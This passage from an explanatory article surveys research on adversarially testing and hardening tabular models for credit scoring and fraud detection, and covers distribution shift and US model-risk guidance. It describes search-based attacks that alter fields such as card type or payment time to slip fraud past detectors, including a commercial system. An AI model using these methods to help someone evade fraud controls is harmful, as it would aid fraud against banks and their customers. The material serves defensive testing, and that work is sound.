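A distance measure might rank these rows in any order, depending on how it scales the columns. The utility shows that only the first two are worthwhile for a fraudster. It also rules out the huge payments in the lowest-scoring rows of Hall's grid search.

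Kireev and colleagues find such rows with a greedy search that uses only the model's predictions. At each step, it makes the single change that moves the prediction furthest per unit of cost. They tested it on IEEE-CIS, a public dataset of about 600,000 card and online transactions, and assumed that a fraudster could change the payment card type, email domain and device type. Keeping 10 or 100 candidates during the search succeeded no more often than keeping one, probably because three columns leave few combinations to explore.

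Nearly every attack on TabNet succeeded when the budget was unlimited, and attacks earned up to about $125 each on average. Attacks on logistic regression succeeded at least 50 percentage points less often, but that model classified only 62% of transactions correctly even without an attack.

On a dataset of 300,000 home loan applicants, the average profit was between $400,000 and $600,000 per attack. With profits this large, almost any change is worth its cost, so the utility test excludes few rows. The estimate also depends on the generous assumptions that the attacker could change 28 of the 33 columns and that these columns are independent of one another. Some of the rows might therefore fail a coherence check.

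### Why it matters which rows people would produce

Kireev and colleagues also trained models on altered rows to make the models harder to fool. One version assumed an attacker with the same budget for every row. The other set each row's budget to the attacker's gain from that row minus the profit margin, so the training concentrated on the most valuable frauds. The table shows how accurately TabNet then classified ordinary IEEE-CIS transactions.

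| Training | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 77% |
| Same budget for every row, $1 | 73% |
| Same budget for every row, $10 | 69% |
| Same budget for every row, $30 | 66% |
| Budget set by gain, margin of $500 | 75% |
| Budget set by gain, margin of $100 | 70% |
| Budget set by gain, margin of $0 | 68% |

A model trained without the three changeable columns was 68.5% accurate, and attacks limited to those columns could not affect it. The strictest versions of both kinds of training therefore did no better than leaving the columns out.

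The home-loan data show more clearly why it matters which rows someone would produce. Training with the same budget for every row did little to deter attackers who chose their targets by profit, and at one setting their profit rose. Setting each row's budget by the attacker's gain, with a margin of $1 million, cut the attack success rate by 40% and left accuracy unchanged at 68%. But with a margin of $300,000, accuracy fell to 57%.

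The main weakness of this approach is that the bank has to estimate the attacker's aims, costs, budget and gains. Kireev and colleagues acknowledge that their defences rely on strong assumptions about these. Incentives also explain only deliberate changes, so the utility test cannot estimate how often a broken data feed will leave repayment statuses missing.

### Equal test scores, different behaviour

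There is good experimental evidence that a held-out test misses important faults. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) calls a training process underspecified if it can produce many models that do equally well on held-out data. If those models have learned different patterns, they may behave differently once the data change, and the test score can't be used to choose between them.

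One of their experiments used the health records of 703,782 patients of the US Department of Veterans Affairs to predict acute kidney injury, a sudden loss of kidney function, up to 48 hours ahead. The researchers trained 15 recurrent neural networks, which read a patient's record in chronological order, using three designs and five random seeds for each. A seed sets the arbitrary starting values for training. The networks scored between 34.59 and 36.61 on a measure of how well they picked out the rare positive cases, so they would look almost equal on an ordinary test.

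The researchers then shifted the time of day of every entry in the test records and removed blood tests that weren't directly relevant to diagnosing kidney injury. Doctors tend to order extra tests, at unusual hours, for patients they are worried about. A model can learn to use these habits as a warning sign instead of the patient's physiology, but the habits differ between hospitals and can change over time.

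After the changes, the networks performed worse and their scores varied much more. Two networks that differed only in their random seed reacted very differently, and their flipped decisions were mostly for different patients and times. In a preliminary experiment, a network trained without the time of day did just as well on the ordinary test.

These tests resemble comparing two points on an ICE curve. D'Amour and colleagues call such a test a contrastive evaluation, because it changes part of an input and checks whether the prediction responds as it should. The researchers, though, chose changes that they had reason to expect would have little effect on the prediction. A search might find the same weakness, but someone would still have to recognise that the time of a blood test should matter less than its result.

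An experiment on text models suggests that one kind of test is not enough. D'Amour and colleagues trained 100 versions of the language model BERT to decide whether one sentence follows from another. The models' accuracy on ordinary test data varied by less than one percentage point. The researchers then tested them on 12 harder sets, which contained spelling errors, misleading negations and similar traps. On nine of these, the models' accuracy had a rank correlation below 0.2 with their accuracy on the ordinary data. Results on different kinds of trap were also mostly weakly correlated, so a model that did well on one kind could still do badly on another.

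A bank's search results therefore apply to one trained model. If the bank retrains on the same data with a different seed, some of the faults may appear in different regions. The experiments used neural networks, and boosted trees may vary less. However, Hooker and Mentch's simulations suggest that any flexible model is unreliable where it has no data. The altered records also show only what would happen if the timing of blood tests changed, not how often hospitals change it.

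Some failures come from patterns in the training data rather than chance differences between models. D'Amour and colleagues mention a model for diagnosing skin cancer that relied on the ink marks doctors had drawn around suspicious lesions. The marks did predict cancer in the training data, so training favored models that used them. A retrained model would probably have the same fault, and the fault would raise its score on a held-out test.

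### What happens to accuracy when the data change

For *Benchmarking Distribution Shift in Tabular Data with TableShift*, Gardner, Popović and Schmidt (2023) collected 15 tabular datasets. For each one, they trained models on some groups of people or institutions and tested them on real rows from other groups. The table shows the difference in accuracy between new rows from the training groups and rows from the other groups, using the better of two kinds of boosted trees.

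| Task | How the test groups differ | Change in accuracy, percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Will a student answer correctly? | School | −34.5 |
| Will a borrower repay a home-equity loan? | Risk level estimated by another company | −22.6 |
| Does a person on a low income have public health insurance? | Disability status | −14.5 |
| Does a college have a low completion rate? | Type of institution | −11.2 |
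| Will a diabetic patient return to hospital within 30 days? | Source of admission | −5.9 |
| Does a worker earn at least $56,000? | Region | −1.3 |

The median fall across all 15 tasks was 5.1 points. Gardner and colleagues included only tasks with a statistically significant gap, so this is not an estimate of what a typical model loses after deployment.

The researchers distinguish three possible causes of the falls in accuracy, which are changes in the inputs, changes in how common each outcome is, and changes in the relation between inputs and outcomes. Only the change in how common each outcome is was clearly related to the loss of accuracy, with a correlation of about 0.7. The four tasks where this changed most, including home-equity loans, also lost the most accuracy.

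A change in how often each outcome occurs can reduce accuracy without moving any rows into sparse regions. Suppose a model correctly classifies 90% of the customers who repay but only 50% of those who default. If 20% of customers default, its accuracy is 82%. If a recession raises the default rate to 50% and the customers in each group look the same as before, the model's error rate within each group stays the same, but its overall accuracy falls to 70%. A lender could have predicted this drop from the separate error rates for the two groups, but not from a search for adversarial examples.

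In *TableShift*, accuracy on the old groups and the change in outcomes together explained 99% of the variation in accuracy on the new groups. That seems to leave little for sparse regions to explain, but the figure comes from only 15 tasks, and averages can hide a small region with a high error rate, as the arithmetic above shows. An exploratory analysis in the paper also found that the models' predictions changed almost exactly in step with the inputs, and the paper suggests that changes in the inputs may account for much of the remaining loss. *TableShift* therefore doesn't refute the deployment argument, but it shows that sparse regions are not the first place to look for the cause of a large fall in accuracy.

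A bank's model usually faces later customers, not customers from a different kind of school or college. *TabReD* (2024) is closer to this situation because it splits industrial datasets by time and includes gradual drift. It reports that these conditions cause difficulties for some tabular models and techniques. It also notes that its collection favours large industrial datasets with many engineered features and leaves out medicine, science and social data.

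### How much evidence is there of real attacks?

If applicants searched for a model's weak points, one might expect to find documented cases. Raff, Benaroch and Farris (2025), in *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks*, looked for malicious attacks on machine-learning systems outside research. They found that supposedly real-world cases often did not qualify. Some happened only in a laboratory. In others, researchers attacked a real product without intending harm, or a criminal could have achieved the same thing more easily by other means.

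They discuss eight cases in detail, mostly from a public list kept by the research organisation MITRE. One involves a malware detector, another a spam filter, and another a hat with a printed patch that confuses face recognition. In the clearest crime, fraudsters in China used stolen photographs and deepfakes to pass a tax office's face-recognition check, and obtained $77 million with false invoices. None of the eight cases involved a credit model.

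This is weak evidence that attacks on credit models are rare. If someone gets a loan with carefully chosen lies, the bank may record it as ordinary fraud or as a default, and it has good reasons not to publish details. Raff and colleagues think an attacker with limited access could realistically evade a model, and that banks are among the organisations at higher risk because a successful attack pays so well.

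They also show how much depends on the frequency of attacks. Let A be the accuracy of an ordinary model and p the share of rows that come from attackers. If every attack on the ordinary model succeeds, and all errors cost the same, then a hardened model makes fewer errors only if its loss of accuracy is smaller than

$$z = A\,p.$$

If the original model is 95% accurate and attacks make up 1% of rows, the hardened model's accuracy has to stay above 94.05%. If attacks make up only 0.01% of rows, it has to stay above 94.99%, so the model can lose almost no accuracy. A fraudulent loan may cost a bank much more than an ordinary error, and giving up more accuracy would then be worthwhile.

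### A fraud detector with a plausible adversary

Payment fraud is a good test of the argument because the true label is known. A fraudulent payment is still fraudulent if the criminal changes the email address or the device, so a model that accepts it is wrong. Fraudsters also have a reason to adapt. *Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Data* (Cartella, Anunciação and colleagues, 2021) notes that fraudsters constantly develop new ways to get past detection systems, so companies have to keep updating their models.

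Researchers at Sony adapted three attacks that need only a model's predictions. The original versions assumed a decision threshold of 0.5. Fraud models often use a much lower threshold because fraud is rare, so the attacks stopped at rows that the system would still have blocked. On the German Credit data, where the threshold was 0.192, none of the attacks succeeded until the researchers corrected the assumed threshold. All three then succeeded on every row.

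They also made the changes harder for a human investigator to notice. They assumed that investigators would check ten of the 20 columns, and penalised changes to those. For one of the attacks, this reduced the number of changes to these columns from 592 to 214 over 82 applications, or from about seven per application to fewer than three.

In one example from the German Credit experiment, changing only the code for the applicant's checking account status lowered the risk score from 0.275 to 0.127. The experiment has the usual problem with labels, because the researchers used risky loan applications in place of frauds, and the lower score may be justified if the new code is true.

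Their final experiment avoids this problem. They used their own model as a stand-in to alter 44 fraudulent transactions, then sent them to a fraud-detection system in commercial use. The system gave 35 of them a lower risk score than the original transaction. It accepted six of the 44 (13.6%) without a human check. With so few transactions, the 95% confidence interval for the acceptance rate runs from about 5% to 27%.

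This result shows that rows found by a search can get past a real system, even when the attacker searches on a different model. The researchers made all 44 rows themselves, so the result isn't evidence that criminals were already sending such rows. For confidentiality reasons, Cartella and colleagues published only the totals, so nobody outside the company can check which weaknesses the accepted transactions exploited or whether ordinary frauds exploited the same ones.

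### What a direct test would require

None of these experiments compares the regions found by a search with the errors a model later makes on its own customers. Gardner and colleagues measured errors on new groups without first searching for weak points, and D'Amour and colleagues altered the records themselves. A direct test would have four steps:

1. Train a model on the earlier rows of a dated table, and run a search on it.
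2. Write down the regions where the search finds odd predictions, such as a range of values for each of two or three columns, before looking at any later rows.
3. For each region, choose a comparison region that has about as few training rows but in which the search found nothing odd.
4. Count the later rows that fall in each region, and compare the error rates.

The comparison regions matter because a model may make more errors wherever data are scarce. If the model made no more errors in the regions the search found than in other sparse regions, a tester could skip the search's queries and look for places with few rows instead.

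The test would need a large table. Suppose the error rate is 60% in the regions from the search and 30% in the comparison regions. Detecting this difference with 80% probability, at the usual 5% significance level, would take about 42 later rows from each kind of region. If each kind made up 0.1% of the data, the researchers would need about 42,000 later rows in total.

Hall's credit card data are unsuitable because they record only one month's outcomes. *TabReD* is a better source, since it has time-based splits and some tables with more than a million rows. Many of its columns lack precise descriptions, so an expert would struggle to judge which predictions look odd, but the recorded outcomes would still show which predictions are wrong.

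## What can be done about the faults a search finds?

Many faults in a model for tabular data have a simple fix, such as a check on incoming records or a rule for missing values. Retraining on the altered rows can also help, although a different search may still find faults in the new model. The right fix depends on why the prediction is wrong, so a tester first has to sort the rows by the cause of the error.

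### Sorting the rows

A search can return thousands of rows, many of them near-copies of each other. Four steps reduce them to a list that a person can read:

1. Discard rows that break a feature constraint. If the bank's software would have accepted such a row, record that as a separate fault.
2. Undo unnecessary changes. Put each altered column back to its starting value in turn and query the model. If the decision doesn't revert, leave the column restored.
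3. Group the rows by the columns that are still altered and the direction of each change.
4. Show someone who knows lending a few random rows from each group, and ask for the correct decision before revealing the model's.

Step 2 takes one query per altered column. Suppose a search on the first invented scorer changes a customer's months late from 2 to 1, their last payment from €100 to €300, and their age. Restoring the original age doesn't change the decision, so the age change is discarded. Restoring either of the other two values brings back the refusal, so the row belongs in the group "less late and higher payment".

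In step 4, the expert may find that the model is wrong, that it is right, or that nobody could tell. Checking ten rows per group is fairly informative. If the expert judges that the model is wrong on all ten, we can be 95% confident that it is wrong on at least 74% of the group.

### Matching the remedy to the fault

| Fault | Remedy |
|---|---|
| The system scores an impossible row | Check records before they reach the model |
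| A missing value counts as good news | Give missing values their own rule, or train on rows with gaps |
| An extreme prediction rests on a handful of rows | Regularisation |
| The prediction moves in the wrong direction | A monotonic constraint |
| The prediction is flat where data are scarce | Send those cases to a person, and collect outcomes |
| A cheap lie changes the decision | Verify the field, drop it, or retrain on altered rows |

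Input checks enforce the table's feature constraints on live data. Hall and Burt also recommend using anomaly detectors and comparing each prediction with that of a simpler, trusted model. A large disagreement is a reason to look at the record.

A model assertion is a rule that acts on the prediction instead of the input. In one of Hall and Burt's examples, a model predicts that a wealthy customer is about to default, and the rule checks whether that customer has recently made large prepayments. A bank could also use assertions where the training data is sparse, for instance by sending a case to a loan officer whenever fewer than 50 customers in that data had a similar repayment record.

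The safest way to handle a missing repayment status is to refuse to score the record. If the bank has to score it, the developers can delete the status from a random 5% of training rows, so that the model learns the average risk of customers whose other columns look similar. This would remove the undeserved benefit that Hall's model gives customers with a missing status. But it assumes that values go missing by chance, and the model would underestimate the risk if late payers were more likely to have a missing status.

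Regularisation shrinks predictions that rest on few rows. In XGBoost, the value of a new leaf is roughly

$$w = \frac{\sum_i (y_i - p_i)}{\sum_i p_i(1-p_i) + \lambda},$$

where the sums run over the training rows in the leaf, y is 1 for a default and 0 otherwise, p is the probability predicted so far, and λ is the strength of the penalty. Suppose every customer in a leaf defaulted and the prediction so far is 0.5. The table shows the new prediction if the model adds the whole leaf value.

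| Customers in the leaf | λ = 0 | λ = 1 | λ = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.88 | 0.70 | 0.53 |
| 300 | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.85 |

The penalty does little when a sparse region shares a leaf with a crowded one. In the two-tree loan model, an income of €30 million falls in the same leaf as €30,000. That leaf may contain thousands of customers, so the penalty barely shrinks its value, even though none of them earns close to €30 million.

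### Why a monotonic constraint leaves the flat stretch flat

If the predicted risk should rise with months of delay, the constraint is

$$f(z_2) \ge f(z_1) \quad \text{whenever} \quad z_2 > z_1.$$

XGBoost enforces a monotonic constraint by rejecting any split that would put the leaf values in the wrong order and by preventing later splits from undoing that order. The constraint therefore repairs a curve that falls where it should rise. But it still allows a flat curve, because the values on the two sides of a split can be equal.

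The prediction can rise between two and eight months of delay only if some tree has a split in that range. The algorithm adds a split only if it reduces the training loss by enough, and with so few customers, a split there seldom does. Stronger regularisation makes such a split even less likely. Hall's model was constrained, and its predictions were still almost flat above two months.

Developers could set the slope by hand in a GA2M, which Hall and Burt mention. This type of model adds up one curve per feature plus some for pairs of features, so a person can edit a curve directly. A logistic regression would also keep raising the predicted risk with each month of delay. In both cases, the slope in the sparse region is an assumption.

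Only outcomes can show what the slope should be. If the model predicts 0.56 for customers eight months behind and the true default rate is 0.70, a bank would need about 90 such customers to detect the difference with 80% probability. With existing cardholders, the bank can wait for enough cases to accumulate. With loan applicants, it sees outcomes only for the people it lends to, so it would have to lend to some people it normally refuses and accept the losses.

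### Retraining on altered rows

Adversarial training adds altered rows to the training data with their correct labels. It aims to solve

$$\min_\theta \; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \; \max_{\substack{x' \in V \\ c(x_i,\,x') \le B}} L\big(f_\theta(x'),\, y_i\big),$$

where θ stands for everything the model learns, V is the set of valid rows, c is the cost of the changes and B is the attacker's budget. The inner part finds the worst affordable version of each row, and the outer part fits the model to those versions. In practice, developers alternate between the two. They search, add the rows, retrain, and search again, because the retrained model has different weak points.

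The formula gives each altered row the label of its starting row. This is justified when the altered row is a false record of the same person, or when the expert has confirmed that the outcome wouldn't change. The customer in Hall's data whose September status was deleted did default, so her altered row can keep that label. The row in which she pays NT$634,199 has no known outcome, and labelling it "default" would train the model to treat huge payments as a sign of default.

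Adding many altered rows can also skew the model's predictions. Suppose a table has 20,000 customers, 22% of whom defaulted, and the developers add 4,000 altered rows labelled "default". The default rate in the training data rises to 35%, and the model will tend to overestimate everyone's risk. The developers can avoid this by replacing the original rows with their altered versions, or by keeping both and splitting one row's weight between them.

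Dyrmishi and colleagues found that adversarial training was the most common defence in research on tabular attacks, used in 18 studies. But 19 studies tested their attack against no defence, 15 against one, and only 4 against several.

### Feedzai: altering what the fraudster controls

Besides raw data, a fraud model usually uses engineered features, such as the number of payments on a card in the past 24 hours. A fraudster can't set that count directly. Raising it from 5 to 12 would mean moving other payments into the 24 hours, which would change other features too.

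In *Adversarial training for tabular data with attack propagation* (2023), Melo, Bravo and colleagues, most of whom worked at the fraud-detection software company Feedzai, therefore altered only the raw fields and then updated the engineered ones. Some updates are exact. For example, if a card's total for the past hour is 1,200 and the fraudster cuts the current payment from 100 to 50, the total becomes 1,150. If the fraudster switches to a new card, the card's payment count becomes 1.

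Changing the time of a payment is harder, because it changes which other payments fall within the window. Recomputing the affected features for every candidate would be slow, so the researchers estimated them. For large groups, such as all payments to one shop in a month, they looked up the average value at the new time. For small groups, they trained regression models to predict the new value and dropped the features that these models estimated badly. Dropping those features didn't noticeably reduce the fraud model's performance.

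They also gave each change a cost, after interviewing fraud experts:

| Change | Cost |
|---|---|
| Network details, such as the IP address | 3 |
| Location | 4 |
| Time of the payment | up to 18 |
| Amount | up to 26 |
| New card number only | 33 |
| Entirely new card | 49 |

All the changes together cost 100. A budget of 30 rules out a new card, while a budget of 65 allows one.

The data covered about 34 million online card payments, 1.2% of them fraudulent, with around 250 features engineered for a working system. The researchers trained boosted trees on ten weeks of payments, validated them on the next four and tested them on the following six. Before any hardening, the model caught 58% of frauds while wrongly flagging 1% of legitimate payments.

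Random changes to the raw fields got between 20% and 80% of attacked frauds past the model, depending on the budget. A greedy search did better at nearly every budget. At each step, it tried a grid of values for every field and kept the single best change. The researchers used this search to alter a share of the frauds in the training data, continued the boosting, and repeated the cycle. They chose to alter 5% of the frauds because a larger share improved resistance faster at first but ended at a similar level and caused a bigger drop in accuracy on ordinary payments.

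The models were scored by partial AUC, which measures how well a model catches fraud while wrongly flagging at most 1% of legitimate payments. Retraining prevented a drop of about 30% in this score under moderate attacks. Under the strongest attacks, the original model did no better than guessing. On unaltered payments, the retrained models scored 4–7% lower than the original.

Whether that is a good trade depends on how common such attacks are. If the retrained model lost no further performance under a moderate attack, it would do better overall than the original once 13–23% of frauds were attacks of this kind. The experiment's main weakness is that Melo and colleagues tested the retrained models only with the same search algorithm that had produced the training rows. They did vary its budget, and a model trained for a budget of 30 withstood small attacks better than models trained for larger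 budgets.

### TabularBench: gains and costs across 200 models

In *TabularBench*, Simonetto, Ghamizi and Cordy (2024) compared defences on a larger scale. They trained more than 200 neural networks, with and without adversarial training, using five designs and five datasets. They then attacked the networks with CAA, which runs a gradient attack first and a genetic search where the gradient attack fails.

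The attacks targeted only the rows that matter most to a defender, such as phishing addresses or loans that ended in default. The table shows how many of these rows each network still caught under attack and its overall accuracy on ordinary rows.

| Dataset | Network | Caught under attack: ordinary training | Caught under attack: adversarial training | Overall accuracy: ordinary training | Overall accuracy: adversarial training |
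|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing | TabTransformer | 8.9% | 56.7% | 94.0% | 93.1% |
| Phishing | RLN | 10.8% | 56.2% | 94.5% | 93.3% |
| Phishing | VIME | 49.5% | 69.8% | 92.8% | 92.5% |
| Phishing | STG | 58.0% | 90.0% | 92.0% | 86.2% |
| Phishing | TabNet | 11.0% | 91.8% | 94.6% | 70.0% |
| Lending Club | TabTransformer | 7.9% | 70.3% | 63.3% | 59.0% |
| Lending Club | RLN | 0.0% | 63.0% | 64.1% | 62.8% |
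| Lending Club | VIME | 2.4% | 10.4% | 64.5% | 65.1% |
| Lending Club | STG | 53.6% | 12.1% | 64.6% | 78.8% |
| Lending Club | TabNet | 0.4% | 0.0% | 65.6% | 79.9% |

In one of the best results, RLN went from catching none of the attacked bad loans to catching 63%, and its overall accuracy fell by only 1.3 percentage points.

Some of the other figures are misleading on their own. TabNet appears to resist attacks on the phishing data best because it labels most addresses as phishing, and its accuracy falls to 70%. On the Lending Club data, STG and TabNet become more accurate because they approve nearly everyone. About 80% of borrowers repay, so a model that approved every loan would be about 80% accurate but catch none of the loans that default. A tester should therefore compare the error rate for each class before and after retraining.

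Simonetto and colleagues also added synthetic rows during training. On the Lending Club data, rows from a variational autoencoder raised VIME's score under attack from 10.4% to 66.1% but lowered its accuracy by a further 2.3 points. For RLN, rows from a different generator lowered the score under attack from 63.0% to 32.0%. No generator was best in every comparison, but the simplest, which mixes half the columns of one row with half of another from the same class, was best in 7 of 20.

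All of these models are neural networks, so the figures don't tell a bank how much boosted trees would gain.

### Hardened against one search, weak against another

Retraining may correct a model's predictions on the added rows without removing the underlying fault. Suppose every added row has a last payment of €200 to €300. A tree can predict a high risk in a small region around those rows and leave its prediction at €400 unchanged. A search that prefers small changes might then miss the fault, while one that allows larger changes would find it at once.

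Simonetto and colleagues increased the permitted distance on the phishing data from 0.5 to 5. TabNet then detected none of the attacked addresses after adversarial training alone, but more than 40% when it had also trained on synthetic rows. The type of search also matters. On the network traffic data, an undefended TabNet withstood the gradient attack but not the genetic search.

Testing a model on rows made to fool other models is also useful. *CAA* rows made for one model often fool another, according to *On the Robustness of Tabular Foundation Models* (2025). On the intensive-care data, XGBoost was only 56.7% accurate on rows made to fool TabICL, a tabular foundation model. How well the rows transferred varied widely, mostly with the dataset and the two models.

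The practical answer is to test a repaired model in several ways:

- Repeat the original search from new starting rows.
- Run a different kind of search, for example a greedy one if the training rows came from a genetic algorithm.
- Increase the budget, both for the size of the changes and for the number of queries.
- Try rows that fooled other models.

Any new input checks should be in place during these tests, and the search should account for them, since an applicant will face the whole system. If a search from 400 random customers finds nothing, it would probably succeed on fewer than 0.75% of all customers. That limit applies only to the same search with the same settings. For instance, retraining at the Luxembourg bank stopped CoEvA2 completely, but nobody reported trying another attack.

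### What US bank supervisors ask for

For 15 years, the main US guidance on testing bank models was SR 11-7, the Federal Reserve and OCC's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011). The agencies told banks to run tests close to the ones above, which included trying extreme input values, checking whether small changes in inputs cause unexpectedly large changes in outputs, and varying several inputs at once to find unexpected interactions. They also warned that "any single test is rarely sufficient". If a model proved unstable, managers were to consider changing it, relying on it less or limiting its use.

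The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), known as SR 26-2, replaced the 2011 guidance, SR 11-7, on April 17, 2026. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, withdrew the 2011 guidance and a 1997 bulletin on credit scoring the same day in its *Model Risk Management* (2026).

The Federal Reserve's new *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* divides validation into assessing a model's design, comparing its outputs with real outcomes, and monitoring it in use. It lists testing on held-out and later data and critically reviewing data quality as possible tests, but doesn't mention sensitivity analysis, extreme inputs or adversarial examples. The consultancy KPMG likewise finds no prescriptive requirements for sensitivity or stability.

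The guidance is also not binding. The agencies say they will not criticise a bank for departing from it, although they may still act against unsafe practices that result from managing model risk poorly. They expect it to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. It covers boosted trees and other conventional machine learning, but not generative AI. Its definition of a model excludes simple deterministic rules, so it probably excludes many input checks and model assertions.

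US bank supervisors therefore don't require a search for adversarial examples. A bank can still run such a search to meet the guidance's broader aim of identifying a model's limitations and errors. In April 2026, the OCC said the agencies planned to ask for public comment on model risk management, including banks' use of AI.
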